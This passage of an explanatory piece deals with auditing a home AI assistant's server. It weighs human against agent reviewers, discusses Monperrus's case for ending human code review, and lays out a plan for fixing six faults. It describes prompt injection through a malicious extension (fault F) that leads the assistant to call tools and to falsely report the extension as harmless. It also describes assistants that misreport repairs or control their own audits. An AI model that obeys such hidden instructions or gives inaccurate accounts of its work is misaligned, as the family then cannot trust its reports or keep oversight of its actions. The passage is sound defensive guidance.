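The lesson about choosing auditors applies easily here. If the assistant picks the scanner, writes the prompt for the second reviewer and decides which reviewer's answer to pass on, it has the same control the factories had, so the family should make those choices. The lesson about payment applies less well because a model doesn't earn a fee, so its leniency must have another cause. The experiment also changed several things at once, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

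Repeating some of the measurements may be the most useful idea for a home server. Suppose the assistant reports 20 repairs and a family member retests three at random. The retest has about a 60% chance of catching a false report if five of the 20 are false, but only a 15% chance if one is. Random checks can expose an assistant that is often wrong, but they can't replace a direct test of the few repairs that matter most.

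A retest also needs something to measure, such as whether a port requires a password. Excess rights on a token are harder to measure, because the rights it needs depend partly on what the family wants to use it for.

### Where people and agents differ

The following table compares a family member with the assistant that audits its own server.

| | Family member | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside systems** | Can log in to the router and the cloud provider's console | Needs more credentials, which an attacker could then steal |
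| **What the operator intended** | Knows, or can ask someone at home | Knows only what someone has told it or written down |
| **Accountability** | Can answer for the result | Can't, so the responsibility stays with the family |
| **Attention** | Easily distracted, but much better with a specific instruction | Doesn't get tired, but may stop early or skip a file |
| **Coverage** | A few settings at a time | Every file it is able and willing to open |
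| **Speed** | Hours, or a free weekend | Minutes |
| **Hidden instructions** | May overlook them, but has little reason to obey them | May follow them |

Only particular people have the advantage of knowing what the operator intended. A security consultant who has never met the family knows no more than the assistant about why the group chat is open. In a company, the person who knew may have left. Writing down the purpose of each unusual setting helps the next auditor, whether human or machine.

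Accountability can also make a review worse. Equifax blamed its breach on one employee who forgot to install the patch. Dietrich and colleagues argue that people who expect blame will withhold the truth, and that investigators should look for what caused a mistake instead of whom to blame. About 77% of their respondents agreed that this approach helps. A named person should still be responsible for getting the home server checked, but the family will hear about more mistakes if it doesn't punish whoever left the port open.

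Experienced people may also be harder to persuade with a clean report. On a scale from −2 to +2, administrators with less than a year of experience rated the statement that they trust all their tools at 0.40 on average, while those with more than 20 years rated it at −1.03. This distrust could lead them to ignore a useful warning or work around a protection, but it is healthy when an agent reports that everything is secure.

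Human and agent reviewers differ most clearly in how hidden instructions affect them. If a family member reads the malicious extension in fault F, the hidden text can't make that person call a tool. But the person may not read far enough to find the text, or may approve the extension because the text has already led the assistant to report that the extension is harmless.

### The argument for replacing human review

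In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to inspect every change and leave most of the reviewing to agents. The paper presents no new data and is about code rather than settings, but much of its reasoning could apply to a configuration audit.

Monperrus first points out that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on human review, and that a change often waits more than a day for a reviewer. He cites earlier research which found that reviewers mostly comment on style and minor improvements and seldom catch deep errors. Review has other purposes, such as spreading knowledge within a team, but he thinks agents can serve those too, for example by explaining each change on request.

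The case becomes stronger when agents write the code, because they produce changes faster than people can read them. The queue grows, and reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus considers this worse than a delay, because the approval suggests that someone has properly checked the change. He would have an independent agent review each change and involve a person only when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

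The experiments with planted faults support his low opinion of ordinary human review. A 3% detection rate hardly justifies a day's wait. But adding one sentence about security to the review request raised the rate to 46%, so part of the problem is how teams ask for reviews, which is easy to change.

His evidence that agents do better is weaker. He relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, where the best agents went from solving under 2% of tasks to over 70% in about two years. Those tasks test whether an agent can fix a reported problem, but a reviewer has to find problems nobody has reported. To support his claim that AI scanners outperform many manual reviewers, he cites a comparison of agents and security professionals in penetration testing, which involves breaking into systems rather than reviewing code. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but in Song's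 experiment the same model's results on the same material varied widely between runs.

One of several objections Monperrus answers is that a model may approve a change it doesn't understand, where a person would admit to being unsure. He proposes requiring several independent agents to agree, and training reviewing agents to say when they don't know. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents share blind spots, as Kohli's nine judges did. Monperrus recognises this risk when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, and recommends models that specialise in security. Such models may find more faults, but they may still tend to miss the same ones.

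Another objection is that agents can't judge whether a change fits the long-term design of a system or respects users' privacy. Monperrus replies that line-by-line review was never the right place for such questions and that teams should settle them in design documents, requirements and later monitoring. This is a fair point, and it also applies to configuration audits, where the family should decide who may use the assistant before anyone checks the settings against that decision.

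Monperrus has no full answer to prompt injection. He concedes that human reviewers don't face this problem, and he advises organisations to treat it as a major threat. For fault F, this concession matters more than the rest of his argument.

Even if Monperrus is right about code, his conclusion covers only part of a configuration audit. He would still have people handle high-risk changes, cases where the law requires a named person to be accountable, and any change whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen. That last exception may apply to few code changes, but it applies to many security settings, because the family may never have written down what it wants.

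His argument also doesn't support self-audits, since he wants the reviewing agent to be independent of the one that did the work. The growing queue is a problem when there are many changes to review. A family changes its server's settings perhaps a few times a month, so a person has time to look at each change. A company with thousands of agents can't do that and has to save human attention for the dangerous cases, such as an agent that strangers can start and that also holds an administrator token.

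### Dividing the work on the home server

The family can give each part of the job to whoever can do it best. In the plan below, the "repair program" is the small program that applies approved changes from a separate account.

| Fault | Who finds it | What the family decides | Who repairs it | How to check the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Open control port | Scanner | Which devices need to connect | Repair program closes the port, or a person sets a password | Try to connect from a phone without a password |
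| **B.** Readable key file | Scanner, or the assistant's search of file permissions | Nothing | Repair program restricts the file, and a person replaces the key | Try to open the file from another account |
| **C.** Open group chat with a shell | Scanner | Whether strangers should be able to write | A person restricts the group | Ask a friend who is not on the list to send a message |
| **D.** Sandbox off | Scanner | Whether anyone left it off on purpose | Repair program | Have the assistant try to create a file outside its folder, and look at the server for the file |
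| **E.** Administrator token | A person, in the cloud provider's console | What the backups need to do | A person creates a limited token and revokes the old one | Wait for the next backup, then restore a file |
| **F.** Hidden instructions | A separate model without tools | Whether anyone needs the extension | A person removes it | Confirm that it is gone, and search the records for anything it caused |

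A person should restrict the group chat first, because strangers can use it during the audit. The person should then disable every extension the family can do without for a day. Otherwise, the assistant may carry out the rest of the audit while fault F affects it. Both steps should take a few minutes, and the family doesn't need to know which extension is malicious.

The assistant can then run the scanner, search for readable keys in folders the scanner skips, and list what the backup job does with its token. The person at the provider's console can compare that list with the token's rights, which the list itself doesn't show. Nobody should paste the token into the chat for this.

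The assistant should turn its findings into a few specific questions. Asking "Does anything except the laptop in the living room need to manage the assistant?" is better than asking the family to approve 30 changes, which they may do without reading them. The human reviewers in the experiments needed to know what kind of problem to look for, and a longer list did not help them much.

For most of these faults, a family member only has to answer a question or try something out. Fault E takes more effort because someone has to find the right page in the console and understand what the rights mean, though the assistant can explain them from the provider's documentation. If the assistant gives the new token too few rights, the next backup will fail and the family will notice. A token that still has too many rights won't cause a failure, so someone should read the final list of rights in the console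 even if the backup works.

After that, the scanner can run every night from an account that the assistant doesn't control and send its output directly to a family member's phone. The scanner can't check the cloud provider's console or evaluate a new extension, so the family has to repeat those two checks whenever they create a token or install an extension.
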